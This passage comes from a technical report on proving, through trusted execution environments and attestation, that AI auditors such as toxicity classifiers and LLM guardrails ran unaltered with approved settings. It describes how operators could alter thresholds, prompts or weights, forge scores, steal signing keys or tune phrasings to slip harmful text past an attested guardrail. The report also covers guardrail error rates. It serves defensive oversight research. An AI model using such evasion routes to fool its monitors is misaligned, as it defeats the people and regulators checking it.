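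| Files fetched after launch | Software packages, word lists | Put their expected hashes in the measured image |
| Model weights | A classifier chosen by name | Check the hash of the files before loading them |
| System prompt | Instructions to a language model that judges prompts | Hash the text and include the hash in the attestation |
| Thresholds and other detection settings | Values sent with each request | Record them with each claim, under a signature |

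Detection settings are the easiest of these to change in Lucid's design. The customer, here the chatbot company, sets them in a policy, and each request to the auditor contains the resulting overrides. A policy can restrict an override to an exact value, a minimum or a maximum, but does not by default. Lucid's verifier service enforces these limits when someone saves a policy, and the auditor applies whatever values it then receives. For example, if an auditor reports a prompt as toxic when its score exceeds a threshold, the same code with the same measurement will report a prompt that scores 0.7 as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 and as acceptable at 0.9.

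The choice of model can change the score. Lucid's specification identifies the default classifier by name, `unitary/toxic-bert`, and not by hash. If the auditor downloads the model by that name, it may get files that the publisher has replaced since the last audit.

The developer could prevent this by packing the weights into the measured image, but every model update would then need a new reference value. Or the measured code could contain the hash of the approved weights and load only weights that match it. A more flexible auditor could hash whatever weights it receives and add that hash to the quote, for example by extending a register on Intel TDX. The verifier would then decide whether the model was acceptable.

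Hess and colleagues found a weakness in one of these checks at WhatsApp. Meta hashed the files in each package of models or prompts and then hashed the results together, but it left out the file names. Someone could rename the files, keeping their order, and so swap one prompt for another without changing the package's hash. The reviewers recommended hashing each package as a single archive. Meta did not fix the problem, arguing that the packages contain no executable code and that its internal controls limit the risk. That argument would not be good enough for an AI auditor, because a different prompt can change the auditor's findings without any new code.

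In another case, WhatsApp's software detected an altered package and printed an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta has since changed the service so that it doesn't start when this happens. The reviewers also found that Meta stored its models in a file format that can contain executable code, so a weights file could have changed the program as well as the model. Meta moved to software that doesn't load that format.

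System prompts should be treated like code. If an auditor uses a language model as its judge, an instruction to count insults between friends as harmless could lower thousands of scores. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second review of the WhatsApp service, notes that Cloudflare's log includes hashes of the prompts. Meta now has separate logs for machine images, application containers, models, prompts and the thresholds of its integrity checks, and each TEE's attestation includes proofs for the artifacts that the TEE loads. Separate logs let a reviewer see that only a threshold has changed, without examining the operating system again.

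However, Meta keeps the models and prompts private. An outsider can see when a prompt changed but can't read the new one. A regulator could demand the text, hash it and check that the hash matches the one in the log.

### Lucid's provenance field

Settings that change with each request can't be part of a launch measurement, so an auditor has to record them some other way. Lucid's *ClaimsAuditor Contract Specification*, written for developers who don't use its Python toolkit, includes an optional `provenance` field for the settings that produced a claim. In Lucid's example, an auditor reports a 0.42 risk that a prompt contains hidden instructions, and the field records a threshold of 0.9. The Python toolkit fills in the field automatically, while other developers have to write that code themselves. The claim is unsigned, but the gateway's signed record protects the threshold from later changes.

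Recording the settings in this field is useful, but the record is only as reliable as the software that writes it. A fake auditor could record a threshold of 0.9 while using 0.99. The recorded settings are much better evidence if the measurement matches an auditor whose source code the regulator has checked.

The field is also optional. Lucid's example contains a threshold but no hash of the model, and the model's name would not identify its weights. For the toxicity score of 0.12, the regulator would need the hash of the weights and every setting in effect, including those left at their defaults. An auditor built on a language model should also include the hash of its system prompt. Lucid could require all of this without changing the rest of its format.

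The gateway's record has a similar weakness, because it lists only an ID and version number for the policy behind each decision. The regulator would need a hash of the policy, or a trusted archive of past versions, to know which rules applied when the decision was made.

### Graphics processors

A small classifier can run on an ordinary processor, but auditors built on large language models usually need a graphics processor (GPU). The GPU has its own memory and firmware, which the main processor's memory encryption and launch measurement don't cover. The genuine auditor could therefore send a prompt to a GPU with altered firmware and receive a false score, while the main processor's quote still looked normal.

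In Meta's system, the protected virtual machine checks its NVIDIA H100 GPU before accepting any work. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware and records measurements. The virtual machine then requests a signed report from the GPU, validates it, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. If any check fails, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted channel to the GPU, which carries all prompts, weights and results.

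The two attestations are linked because the code that checks the GPU is part of the measured virtual machine. A regulator who recognises the measurement and knows what the code does can infer that the machine would not have started with an unapproved GPU. The regulator could also ask for the GPU's report and check it directly, using related nonces as Spina and colleagues require.

At the time of the 2025 review, WhatsApp's virtual machines switched on confidential mode in the GPU but never checked the GPU's attestation report. Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity flaw, because a device imitating a GPU could have accepted the same command. Meta now checks the reports from the GPUs and the switches that connect them before the main service starts.

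Some gaps remain even after a successful check. The H100 does not encrypt its memory, and when several H100s share a large model, data passes between them unencrypted. Meta argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of the connections make interception difficult. For GPUs that don't support attestation, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which only the main processor's TEE may access the GPU. They do not consider this fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

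### The WhatsApp audit

Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine all of Private Processing before launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025, with access to the source code and running machines. They assumed that an attacker might be one of Meta's own engineers, much as a regulator has to suspect an AI auditor's operator.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, of which 8 were of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. These are the eight high-severity flaws, with Meta's response to each:

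| Flaw | Meta's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded settings after the measurement | Accepts only certain variables, with short, plain values | Fixed |
| The measurement left out hardware tables supplied by the host | Checks the tables against a hash that the measurement covers | Fixed |
| The app believed the firmware's own report of its patch level | Compares the report with AMD's certificate | Fixed |
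| Quotes had no proof of freshness | Includes a random value from the user's app in each quote | Fixed |
| The app accepted any genuine AMD chip, including chips outside Meta's control | Publishes a log of its chips' certificates | Partly fixed |
| The virtual machines did not check the GPU's report | Checks it before the service starts | Fixed |
| The app accepted entries from the wrong log | Accepts only named logs | Fixed |
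| Outsiders could not rebuild the machine images | Builds them automatically from recorded sources | Partly fixed |

The first two flaws would have let someone change the system's behaviour without changing its measurement. Some environment variables can make a program load additional code, and WhatsApp's virtual machines read their environment variables from a file that the host supplied after launch. The host also supplied the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain instructions that the operating system executes with access to the machine's memory. An AI auditor in a virtual machine would face the same two risks, even if its own code had no mistakes.

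The patch-level flaw shows how a verifier can perform a required check and still get the wrong answer. WhatsApp's app compared the firmware version with a minimum, but it took the version from the quote, which the firmware fills in. Old, attacker-controlled firmware could therefore have reported a newer version. AMD's certificate for the signing key also contains a version, and old firmware can't sign with a newer version's key. The app now requires the versions in the quote and the certificate to match.

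Without a guarantee of freshness, an attacker who once extracted a key from a TEE could have kept using it, with the old quote, on an unprotected machine. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a summary that uses another name for the same service, calls this a permanent backdoor. Meta's new nonce prevents this.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 findings before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. Two of the partly fixed findings were high-severity and would matter a great deal in an audit. Outsiders can now see certificates for the chips that Meta has approved, but cannot confirm that nobody has tampered with them. When the review ended, independent researchers still could not rebuild the machine images from source.

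Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed the system, not from the idea of a TEE, and that other developers are likely to make similar mistakes. One audit can't show how common such mistakes are, but Meta has far more security engineers than most developers of AI auditors, and its system still had eight serious flaws shortly before launch.

Trail of Bits also thinks negative testing would have caught many of them. In negative testing, developers deliberately supply wrong inputs to see whether the system refuses them. The toxicity auditor's developer could replace the weights, raise a threshold and add an unexpected environment variable, one at a time. Each change should either stop the auditor from starting or appear in the quote or the signed record. If the auditor runs normally and neither the quote nor the signed record changes, the chatbot company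 could make the same change without the regulator noticing.

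## How is a particular output tied to the attested program?

After checking a quote, the regulator knows that the company's machine loaded the genuine toxicity auditor. But the quote doesn't include the score of 0.12 in the company's record, so an employee could have changed it from 0.85 after the auditor ran. To rule this out, the regulator needs a cryptographic link between the score and the TEE that the quote describes.

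The report data can tie an output to the attested program, because the quote's signature covers both the report data and the measurement. The auditor can request a new quote for every output and put a hash of the prompt and the score in its report data. Or it can put a public key in the report data of one quote and sign every output with the matching private key.

### A new quote for every output

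After scoring a prompt, the auditor computes

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ prompt ‖ settings ‖ claim)

and requests a quote containing the result. SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, which exactly fills the field on Intel and AMD machines. The regulator recomputes the hash from the nonce, the prompt, the settings and the claim. If the company has changed a 0.85 to 0.12, the hashes differ, and the company can't correct the one in the quote without invalidating the signature.

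The hash should include the prompt. Otherwise, the company could take the score for "What time do you open?" and attach it to an abusive message. The auditor should also put each item's length before the item, because two different records could otherwise form the same string of characters and have the same hash.

This method assumes that the approved code hashes the prompt it actually scored, which the regulator can check by reading the source code. It also assumes that no other software in the TEE can request a quote with report data it chooses. In a protected virtual machine with a full operating system, a compromised logging tool with enough privileges could request a quote for an invented score, and the quote would still contain the right measurement.

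### A signing key in the quote

With the other method, the auditor generates a key pair inside the TEE at startup and requests one quote whose report data contains the public key or its hash. It then signs each claim together with the prompt and settings. The regulator checks the quote once and uses the key to check every signature. Signing takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so the method suits a busy chatbot. Phala advertises signed responses for a 35-billion-parameter language model that it runs on a GPU in a TDX-based TEE.

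The method depends on the private key staying inside the TEE. An attacker who steals it through a software flaw can sign false scores on any computer, long after the auditor has shut down, and the signatures will still verify against the public key in the old quote. Changing the key every hour helps only if someone outside the TEE records when each signed claim arrived, because the attacker can backdate the claims.

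| | New quote for every output | Signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Report data | Hash of the nonce, prompt, settings and claim | Public key or its hash |
| Work for each output | One quote, about 98 milliseconds in one prototype | One signature, under a millisecond |
| What an intruder in the TEE could do | Request false quotes while the access lasts | Steal the key and sign false claims later |
| What the regulator has to keep | A quote for every output | A quote for every key and a signature for every output |

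An auditor could also collect an hour of outputs in a Merkle tree and put the tree's root hash in a single quote. This would avoid both the many quotes and the long-lived key, but the regulator might wait up to an hour for proof of a given score.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that produces a new quote for every output. A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings, and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The TEE measures the wrapper at launch. The developer then loads the private agent, which stays secret and is not measured. For each user message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, hashes the message with the response, and requests a quote containing that hash. The user recomputes the hash, checks the quote's signature, and compares the measurement with one calculated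 from the published wrapper.

The researchers built the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves and simulated three attacks. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, verification failed in all 10 attempts. When they changed a random byte of the quote or, separately, the response shown to the user, it failed in all 100 attempts for each attack. These tests altered only what the scheme checks, namely the measurement, the signature and the hash. The results confirm that the researchers connected the parts correctly, but they don't show whether the system can detect attacks that leave all three intact.

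An output can depend on an outside service that the attestation does not cover. The prototype's content guardrail uses Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The model runs on a commercial service outside the enclave, and the wrapper sends it the text and acts on the answer. The quote therefore proves which code sent the text and handled the answer, but not which weights produced the answer. The wrapper can require a particular certificate to make sure it has reached the real service, and the researchers leave users to decide whether to trust that service. Attestation of an AI auditor built this way would not answer the regulator's question about the model.

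The unmeasured agent is another risk, because if it could run commands inside the enclave, it could bypass the guardrail and perhaps request quotes for its own text. The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts, which the enclave cannot execute.

They also built a version for the messaging app Telegram, in which the agent requests a quote itself when a user asks for one or when a question seems important. This version leaves the user's message out of the hash. In the example conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The response repeats most of the question, so the omission does little harm there. If the response were only a score of 0.12, the quote wouldn't tie it to a particular prompt, and the company could attach the score to any prompt. The agent's reply also includes the line "tee_verified: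 true", but any chatbot can print that, so the user has to request the full quote and check it.

Guardrail checks and response generation took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave than outside it. In one test, Llama Guard's check rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds and response generation from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. These percentages are rough because the times depend heavily on outside services and vary a lot (the 2.83 seconds has a standard deviation of 1.66 seconds). The paper gives an average increase of 34%, which matches the mean of the two measurements from that test, but the mean of all four measurements is 30%.

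Producing a quote took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. An enclave that made quotes one after another could produce about ten a second, or roughly 880,000 a day. That is enough for a small company's chatbot but too few for a very large one. The enclave also needed a more expensive server, mainly because the whole enclave image has to fit in memory. That server costs about $138 a month, 18.5 times as much as the one the researchers consider typical for running the agent without a TEE, which costs about $7.50.

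### Attestable Audits

Some AI auditors produce one result for a whole model instead of a score for each prompt. *Attestable Audits* ties such a result to the model, the audit code and the test questions:

1. A TEE starts from a public image, generates a key pair and publishes a quote containing the public key.
2. The model's developer and the human auditor each check the quote. The developer uses the key to send the encrypted model, and the human auditor sends the encrypted audit code and dataset.
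3. The measured program decrypts everything, runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, and computes hashes of the model, code and dataset.
4. It requests a second quote that ties the hashes to the result, and publishes both in a transparency log.

Neither party sees the other's material, so the developer can't train the model on the test questions and the human auditor can't copy the model.

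The paper's text describes a quote that covers the audit result, but its pseudocode puts only two hashes in the quote, one for the model and one for the code and dataset, and publishes the result separately. A company whose software followed the pseudocode literally could take a genuine quote from an audit that found toxic output in 2.4% of cases and publish it next to a figure of 0.1%. Adding the result to the quote would prevent this.

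After an audit, a TEE can serve the model to users. It loads the model, compares the model's hash with the one in the audit's quote, and shuts down if they differ. Each response comes with a new quote covering the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer could show the quote to a regulator as evidence that a model with a good audit score produced it.

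The researchers tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, with weights stored in 4 bits each, because the enclave had limited memory. An extra attested step can prove that a compressed model came from a certain original, so that the developer can deploy the original and cite the audit of the compressed one. But this step doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, while a 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A regulator should treat the audit result as evidence about the compressed model and ask for further tests of the original.

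The researchers ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks on four set-ups:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores without an enclave, at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| NVIDIA L40S GPU without a TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but that ratio compares the GPU with the ordinary processor without an enclave ($0.12 against $2.61). The TEE's protections account for very little of the 48-fold gap, since they slowed the model by only about 10%. The enclave also needed a server at twice the price, and the rest of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours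 in the enclave and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

### The cost on current GPUs

These overheads are from a 2025 prototype, and TEEs that include a GPU have made them obsolete. *Attestable Audits* predicted that such hardware might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. Later measurements are far lower, though they vary widely.

On NVIDIA's H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput, the amount of text processed per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% for one language model and 21.1% for another. On the newer B300, Phala measured losses of 13% to 22% with ordinary models and up to 25% with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from Confidential.ai, reports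 losses on the B200 of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with the usual software settings.

The figures differ so much because the slowdown depends on how often the software uses the encrypted link between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU itself runs at full speed, and most of the delay comes from sending data and instructions over that link. When several GPUs share a model, encrypting the traffic between them can slow it further. The slowdown is proportionally larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the calculations but not the transfers. According to Phala, the same software lost about 10% of its performance on a slower GPU and about 26% on the B300.

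Confidential mode slows audits that look inside a model more than it slows ordinary use. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) of Tinfoil describe tests that Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran on Tinfoil's platform. Pour Demain ran a 744-billion-parameter model on eight H200 GPUs with a tool that copies out the model's internal activations. Confidential mode slowed this work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. The tool makes the processor send the GPU its operations one at a time instead of replaying a recorded sequence with a single instruction. Running the model this way without the tool still produced a 33% loss, so the copying itself adds very little.

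Cost is a weak reason to leave an auditor unattested. In *OpenPcc* (2026), a framework for serving language models from TEEs, the attestation procedure itself added overhead equal to a single-digit percentage of the GPU's processing time for each request. At the same hourly price, even a 40% loss of throughput would raise the GPU cost in the table only from $0.12 to $0.20. The toxicity auditor's default classifier is small enough to run without a GPU, and *Confidential LLM Inference* found that TEEs on ordinary processors reduced throughput by less than 10%, even with full language models.

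### Lucid's gateway signature

In Lucid's design, the gateway sends the auditors' claims and its own decision to a component called the Attestation Agent, which signs them together. The auditors don't sign their claims themselves. The single signature prevents anyone from pairing the claims from one request with the decision from another.

However, the signed record identifies only the gateway. The Lucid specification gives the record a field for the signer, which contains `lucid-gateway`, but no field for the auditor that produced each claim. Lucid's *ClaimsAuditors*, a guide for developers, nevertheless says the signer field shows who measured a claim. The claim's name doesn't always identify the auditor either, since Lucid lists more than one that can report `toxic_content`.

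The record also has no field for the prompt or its hash. Lucid's *Technical Glossary* describes the finished AI Passport as containing the model's inputs and outputs. This would help only if a signature ties each input to its claims.

To get from the gateway's signature to the auditor's code, the regulator would have to establish five things:

1. The signature came from a TEE. A quote has to contain either the signing key or a hash of the record.
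2. That TEE loaded the approved gateway, whose source code shows that it copies claims without changing them.
3. The gateway received the 0.12 over a connection that ends inside the auditor's TEE. The auditor's quote should contain the key for that connection, or the company could relay a quote from a genuine auditor elsewhere.
4. The measurement in the auditor's quote matches the reference value for the toxicity auditor.
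5. The 0.12 belongs to the prompt in question, and the record shows the settings that produced it.

If the gateway and the auditor share a TEE, the regulator needs only one quote, as long as the measurement includes both programs. Lucid supports this arrangement for "sidecar" auditors, which run alongside the AI model, and gives them its highest trust tier, "TEE-attested".

Customers can also run auditors elsewhere. An auditor on another part of the customer's system identifies itself with a certificate, which shows that it holds a certain key but not what software it runs. An external auditor may need only an API key, which works like a password. The gateway signs the claims in the same way in every case. A record with a genuine TEE signature could therefore contain a score of 0.12 from an unattested program. The passport lists each component's trust tier, which the regulator should check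 before relying on the signature.

The Lucid specification requires every auditor to run in a TEE, except in mock mode, and to provide attestation evidence when it registers with the gateway. But the sample registration message contains only a name, two addresses and a time interval, with no field for an attestation quote. Lucid could tie claims more closely to the attested program by adding the auditor's quote to this message and the auditor's measurement to every claim.

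When a developer publishes an auditor, Lucid registers the hash of the container image with its own verifier. Registration alone doesn't show which image is running, but the hash could serve as a reference value if measured software inside the TEE refused to start any other image.

Lucid's pages also differ on which component signs. In the specification, the gateway signs through the Attestation Agent. In Lucid's *Architecture Overview*, a component called the Verifier bundles the claims and the Attestation Agent adds a hardware signature. (This Verifier enforces policy inside the TEE. Lucid also uses the name for the outside service that checks quotes.) Elsewhere on the same page, a service called the Nanobot signs the bundle with its own key.

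If the hardware produces a quote for each record, that quote is enough to tie the record to a measured program. If the Nanobot signs with its own key, the regulator also needs the quote that contains the key, and a new quote after every restart, because the Nanobot then starts with a new key. The regulator also has to check the measurement of whichever program controls the signing.

According to the Lucid overview, the Nanobot's key stays inside a WebAssembly sandbox, where even an attacker who controls the Nanobot cannot extract it. That is doubtful if the Nanobot hosts the sandbox in its own process, because WebAssembly restricts the code inside the sandbox, while the program outside can normally read the sandbox's memory. Even if the key is safe, the attacker may be able to get the sandbox to sign false claims.

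Lucid chains its signed results by including the hashes of earlier results in each new one. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for private audits, similarly starts its chain of messages from a hash of the dataset. If the company alters an old result, the hashes in later results no longer match it. The company could still remove the most recent results undetected, unless someone outside the company already had a hash that covered them.

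### Attested Inference Receipts

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format that includes many of the fields missing from Lucid's record. The receipt is a small signed file that a program in a TEE issues after processing one request. AIR is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and the current draft expires on 6 January 2027. The table shows how its main fields might apply to the toxicity auditor.

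| Field | In the toxicity example | How the regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The classifier's weights | Compare it with the hash of the approved weights |
| Request hash | The prompt and settings | Recompute it from the request |
| Response hash | The claim of 0.12 | Recompute it from the claim |
| Hash of the quote | The quote containing the signing key | Obtain the quote, hash it and verify it |
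| Measurements | The auditor's software | Compare them with the quote and the reference values |
| Time and sequence number | When the auditor ran, and its place in the series | No independent check |

Lucid's gateway already sends the prompt and the detection settings to the auditor in one request, so a single request hash could cover both.

The receipt format uses the signing-key method. On AWS Nitro, the program puts its public key in a field of the quote. On Intel TDX, it combines the key, a nonce and several other values, putting the length before each variable-length item, and fills the 64 bytes of report data with a SHA-512 hash of the result. The program must use this key only for receipts, because an attacker might otherwise present a signature from another protocol as a receipt.

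Tsyrulnikov describes an attack that succeeds if the recipient checks the signature and the quote separately. An attacker steals a signing key from a flawed program, obtains a valid quote from a different machine, and signs a receipt that refers to that quote. Both the signature and the quote are valid, but they are unrelated. The recipient can detect this only by checking whether the quote contains the key that signed the receipt.

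The program itself writes the measurements in a receipt, so they count as hardware evidence only once the recipient has compared them with the quote. On TDX, the fields for the last two registers are optional, even though those registers often identify the application. A company could supply a receipt that correctly identifies the firmware but omits the auditor, so the regulator should reject any receipt without the register that identifies the auditor.

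Like Lucid's provenance field, a receipt is only as reliable as the code that writes it. The hashes show which request and response the program signed, but not that the model produced that response from that request. A fake auditor could hash the genuine weights, return 0.12 without running them and issue a valid receipt. The regulator rules this out by checking that the measurement matches a program whose behaviour it knows. The receipt also doesn't cover the GPU, which needs a separate check.

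A receipt is weaker evidence of when an output was produced than of what it said. The quote usually dates from when the program started, and the time in the receipt comes from the machine's own clock, which the host controls on Nitro. A regulator who reads the receipts a year later, and did not choose their nonces, would need an independent record of when each one appeared, such as a transparency log. The regulator could not tell from the log whether the company had withheld some receipts, unless the rules required the company to submit every one.

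Hashing does not always keep the contents private. If a response contains only a score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, there are just 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Someone could try to guess a short prompt the same way. To prevent this, the program can add a secret random value before hashing, but then only people who know that value can check the hash.

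Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, has issued receipts on Nitro, on TDX and on a Google machine with an H100. Its software checks the full link between receipt and quote only on Nitro. On the other two, the receipt refers to a quote produced at start-up, and separate evidence covers the signing key. Under the draft, this arrangement does not count as proof that the output came from a TEE.

### Audits with several stages

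A receipt covers one request to one model, and the draft leaves chains of receipts for later versions. But an audit may use one TEE to compress a model, another to run the benchmark and a third to serve the model to users. To connect the stages, the regulator must check that each stage's output hash matches the next stage's input hash. *Attestable Audits* does this with a protocol designed for its own three stages.

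*Cove* (2026) replaces such custom protocols with reusable parts. Developers combine attested computations into multi-stage workflows that let parties who distrust one another keep their weights, code or test data private. The paper expresses three kinds of audit as such workflows: confidential benchmarks, responses from a model with attested capabilities, and a capability check between two parties. The open-source version runs on Intel TDX through Phala's cloud, and the researchers have demonstrated the benchmark workflow end to end.

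Reusable parts could prevent mistakes such as a quote that omits the audit result, because developers would not have to redesign the links each time. The regulator would still have to check the quote and the code for every stage, since a false hash from one stage would carry through to all later stages.

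## Does a valid attestation make the auditor's verdict reliable?

Suppose the genuine toxicity auditor ran with its approved settings and weights, and a sound cryptographic link ties its score of 0.12 to the prompt. The regulator then knows where the score came from, but still has to decide whether it is right. Gloria Z (2026) makes a similar point about privacy in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A TEE can prove that a service runs unaltered code, but users still have to work out whether that code protects their data or keeps all of it.

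An attested auditor can simply judge badly. It can also judge well from material that the company has selected or doctored.

### How often a guardrail is wrong

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, which describes a system that attests each response, also measured the accuracy of its guardrails. The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. It caught 54% of the unsafe cases, and 59% of the cases it flagged were unsafe. Of the cases it labeled safe, 13% were unsafe. A TEE would have signed the wrong verdicts as well as the correct ones.

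The last two percentages depend on how common unsafe messages are. The published figures imply that about 23% of the test cases were unsafe, probably a far larger share than a customer-service chatbot receives. The table applies the same error rates to two sets of 10,000 messages, one with about 23% unsafe and the other with 1%.

| | 23% unsafe, as in the test | 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages caught | 1,240 | 54 |
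| Unsafe messages missed | 1,060 | 46 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 850 | 1,090 |
| Share of flags that are right | 59% | 5% |
| Share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong | 13% | 0.5% |

In the second column, the guardrail misses nearly half of the abuse even though its "safe" verdicts are right 99.5% of the time. A regulator should therefore ask what share of abusive messages the auditor catches, measured on traffic like the company's own. The confidence of 0.95 in Lucid's example can't replace that measurement, because the auditor is reporting on itself. Such values are informative only if somebody has compared them with messages that people have labelled.

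The second guardrail in the experiments, a fact-checking tool called Loki, caught 81% of false statements. But 26% of the statements it passed as factual were false.

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and a newer classifier may do better. These error rates also don't apply directly to Lucid's default, toxic-bert, which is a different model. But they show how large a widely used guardrail's errors can be, and those errors would not show up in a quote.

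Outsiders need the guardrail's source code to know what a measurement stands for, but publishing it also lets a dishonest developer run a private copy, try thousands of phrasings, and keep the ones that get harmful text past the check. The Proof-of-Guardrail paper gives the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way while presenting a valid proof each time. It suggests that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice, and it warns developers not to advertise the proof as a guarantee of safety.

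### Questions about private code

A classifier gives a fixed kind of answer about one message at a time. Some audits need more open-ended judgement, such as whether a company's software works as documented. *Agentic Witnessing*, published in April 2026 by Antony Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes an auditor for such cases, in which a language model reads private files on behalf of an outsider, who receives only short answers.

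The design has three parties: a questioner, the owner of the files, and an auditor program in a TEE. (The paper calls the questioner the "Verifier", although it does much more than check quotes.) An audit proceeds as follows:

1. The owner signs a ticket containing a nonce, the time, the maximum number of questions and the maximum number of file requests per question. The suggested limits are 40 and 50.
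2. The auditor starts in the TEE and generates a key pair. Its quote covers the program's measurement, its public key and the ticket, so both other parties can check which program they are dealing with.
3. The owner hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list, and sends the list to the auditor.
4. The questioner, itself a program built on a language model, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one by one.
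5. The auditor investigates each question by listing, searching and reading files. It may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a simple filter blocks anything else.
6. The owner signs a record of the evidence and the answer. The auditor adds the question and its own signature, which produces a certificate for the questioner.

The record in the last step comes from a transcript hash chain. It begins with

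H₀ = H(hash of the file list ‖ ticket)

and each exchange between the auditor and the owner extends it:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ request ‖ result)

This works like the extendable registers in a TEE. Both sides calculate and sign the chain as they go, so neither can later change, remove or reorder a request without the mismatch showing. The auditor also hashes every file it receives and stops the audit if the hash differs from the one in the list, so the owner can't edit a file after seeing which question is coming.

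The questioner never sees the chain's contents. At the end of the session, the auditor encrypts its full log, including its reasoning, so that only the owner can read it. The owner can produce the log in a later dispute, and checking it against the chain will show whether it is genuine.

One weakness is that the owner learns each answer before signing it and could refuse to sign an answer it dislikes, leaving the questioner without a certificate. The questioner should treat a refusal as a warning.

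### The limit on leaked information

Restricting the replies protects the owner. Without a limit, a dishonest questioner could ask "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?", then ask about each remaining bit until they had the whole key. Each reply is one of four options, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. Someone who learned 80 bits of a 256-bit key would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities to try.

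The limit applies to a single session. Four sessions allow 320 bits, which is more than the whole key, so the owner has to count sessions as well as questions. The calculation also leaves out timing. The questioner may infer from a slow reply that the auditor had to search many files, and in one set of tests reply times ranged from 16 seconds to just over two minutes. Rowstron suggests sending every reply after a fixed delay, for example 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that rate, 40 questions would take over 13 hours.

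Forty questions may also be too few. In audits of 21 codebases, answering five broad questions about each codebase took between 23 and 54 narrow questions. Seven of the 21 audits would have exceeded a single 40-question session.

### Results on 21 codebases

Rowstron chose 21 computer science papers with public code and treated the code as private. As a negative control, he repeated each audit with a paper picked at random from the other 20, so a correct audit should find no match. The last column of the table shows how many answers changed between the two runs.

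| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no | Nearly all, as expected |
| Is there good evidence that the results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | Nearly all, as expected |
| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
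| Are all its cryptographic functions correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The first two rows are encouraging. The auditor never mistook an unrelated paper for the right one, and its five unexpected answers about the right papers seemed correct when Rowstron inspected them. But ruling out an unrelated paper is easy. A dishonest company would submit code that does nearly everything it promised and leaves out one safeguard. An audit of the system's own code provides some evidence on this harder task. An early draft of the paper described limits on questions before the program had them, and the auditor reported them missing.

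The other three rows test consistency, because their questions concern only the code, which was identical in both runs. Even so, 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. The paper puts the change at less than 20%, which is true only if the first two questions are included. On whether the cryptography was correct, the answer for five codebases switched between "yes" and "no". A company could have passed or failed such an audit by luck, and the attestation would have had the same measurement and a valid signature either way.

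Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases and suggests reporting probabilities along with the one-word answers. That would help if the probabilities were accurate. A regulator could also require each audit to be repeated a fixed number of times and every result reported, which would show how stable the verdict is.

As a further check, Rowstron gave the code, the papers and the first set of verdicts to Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, and told it to reach its own conclusions before comparing. Gemini CLI agreed on the first two questions for every codebase but objected to 11 of the other verdicts or the reasons for them. In one case, the auditor had described a project called StreamBox as complete and tested, but Gemini CLI found source files with no working code. The assistant used the same underlying model as the auditor, so the comparison would tend to miss mistakes the model makes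 consistently, and nobody checked every verdict by hand.

### When the model is outside the TEE

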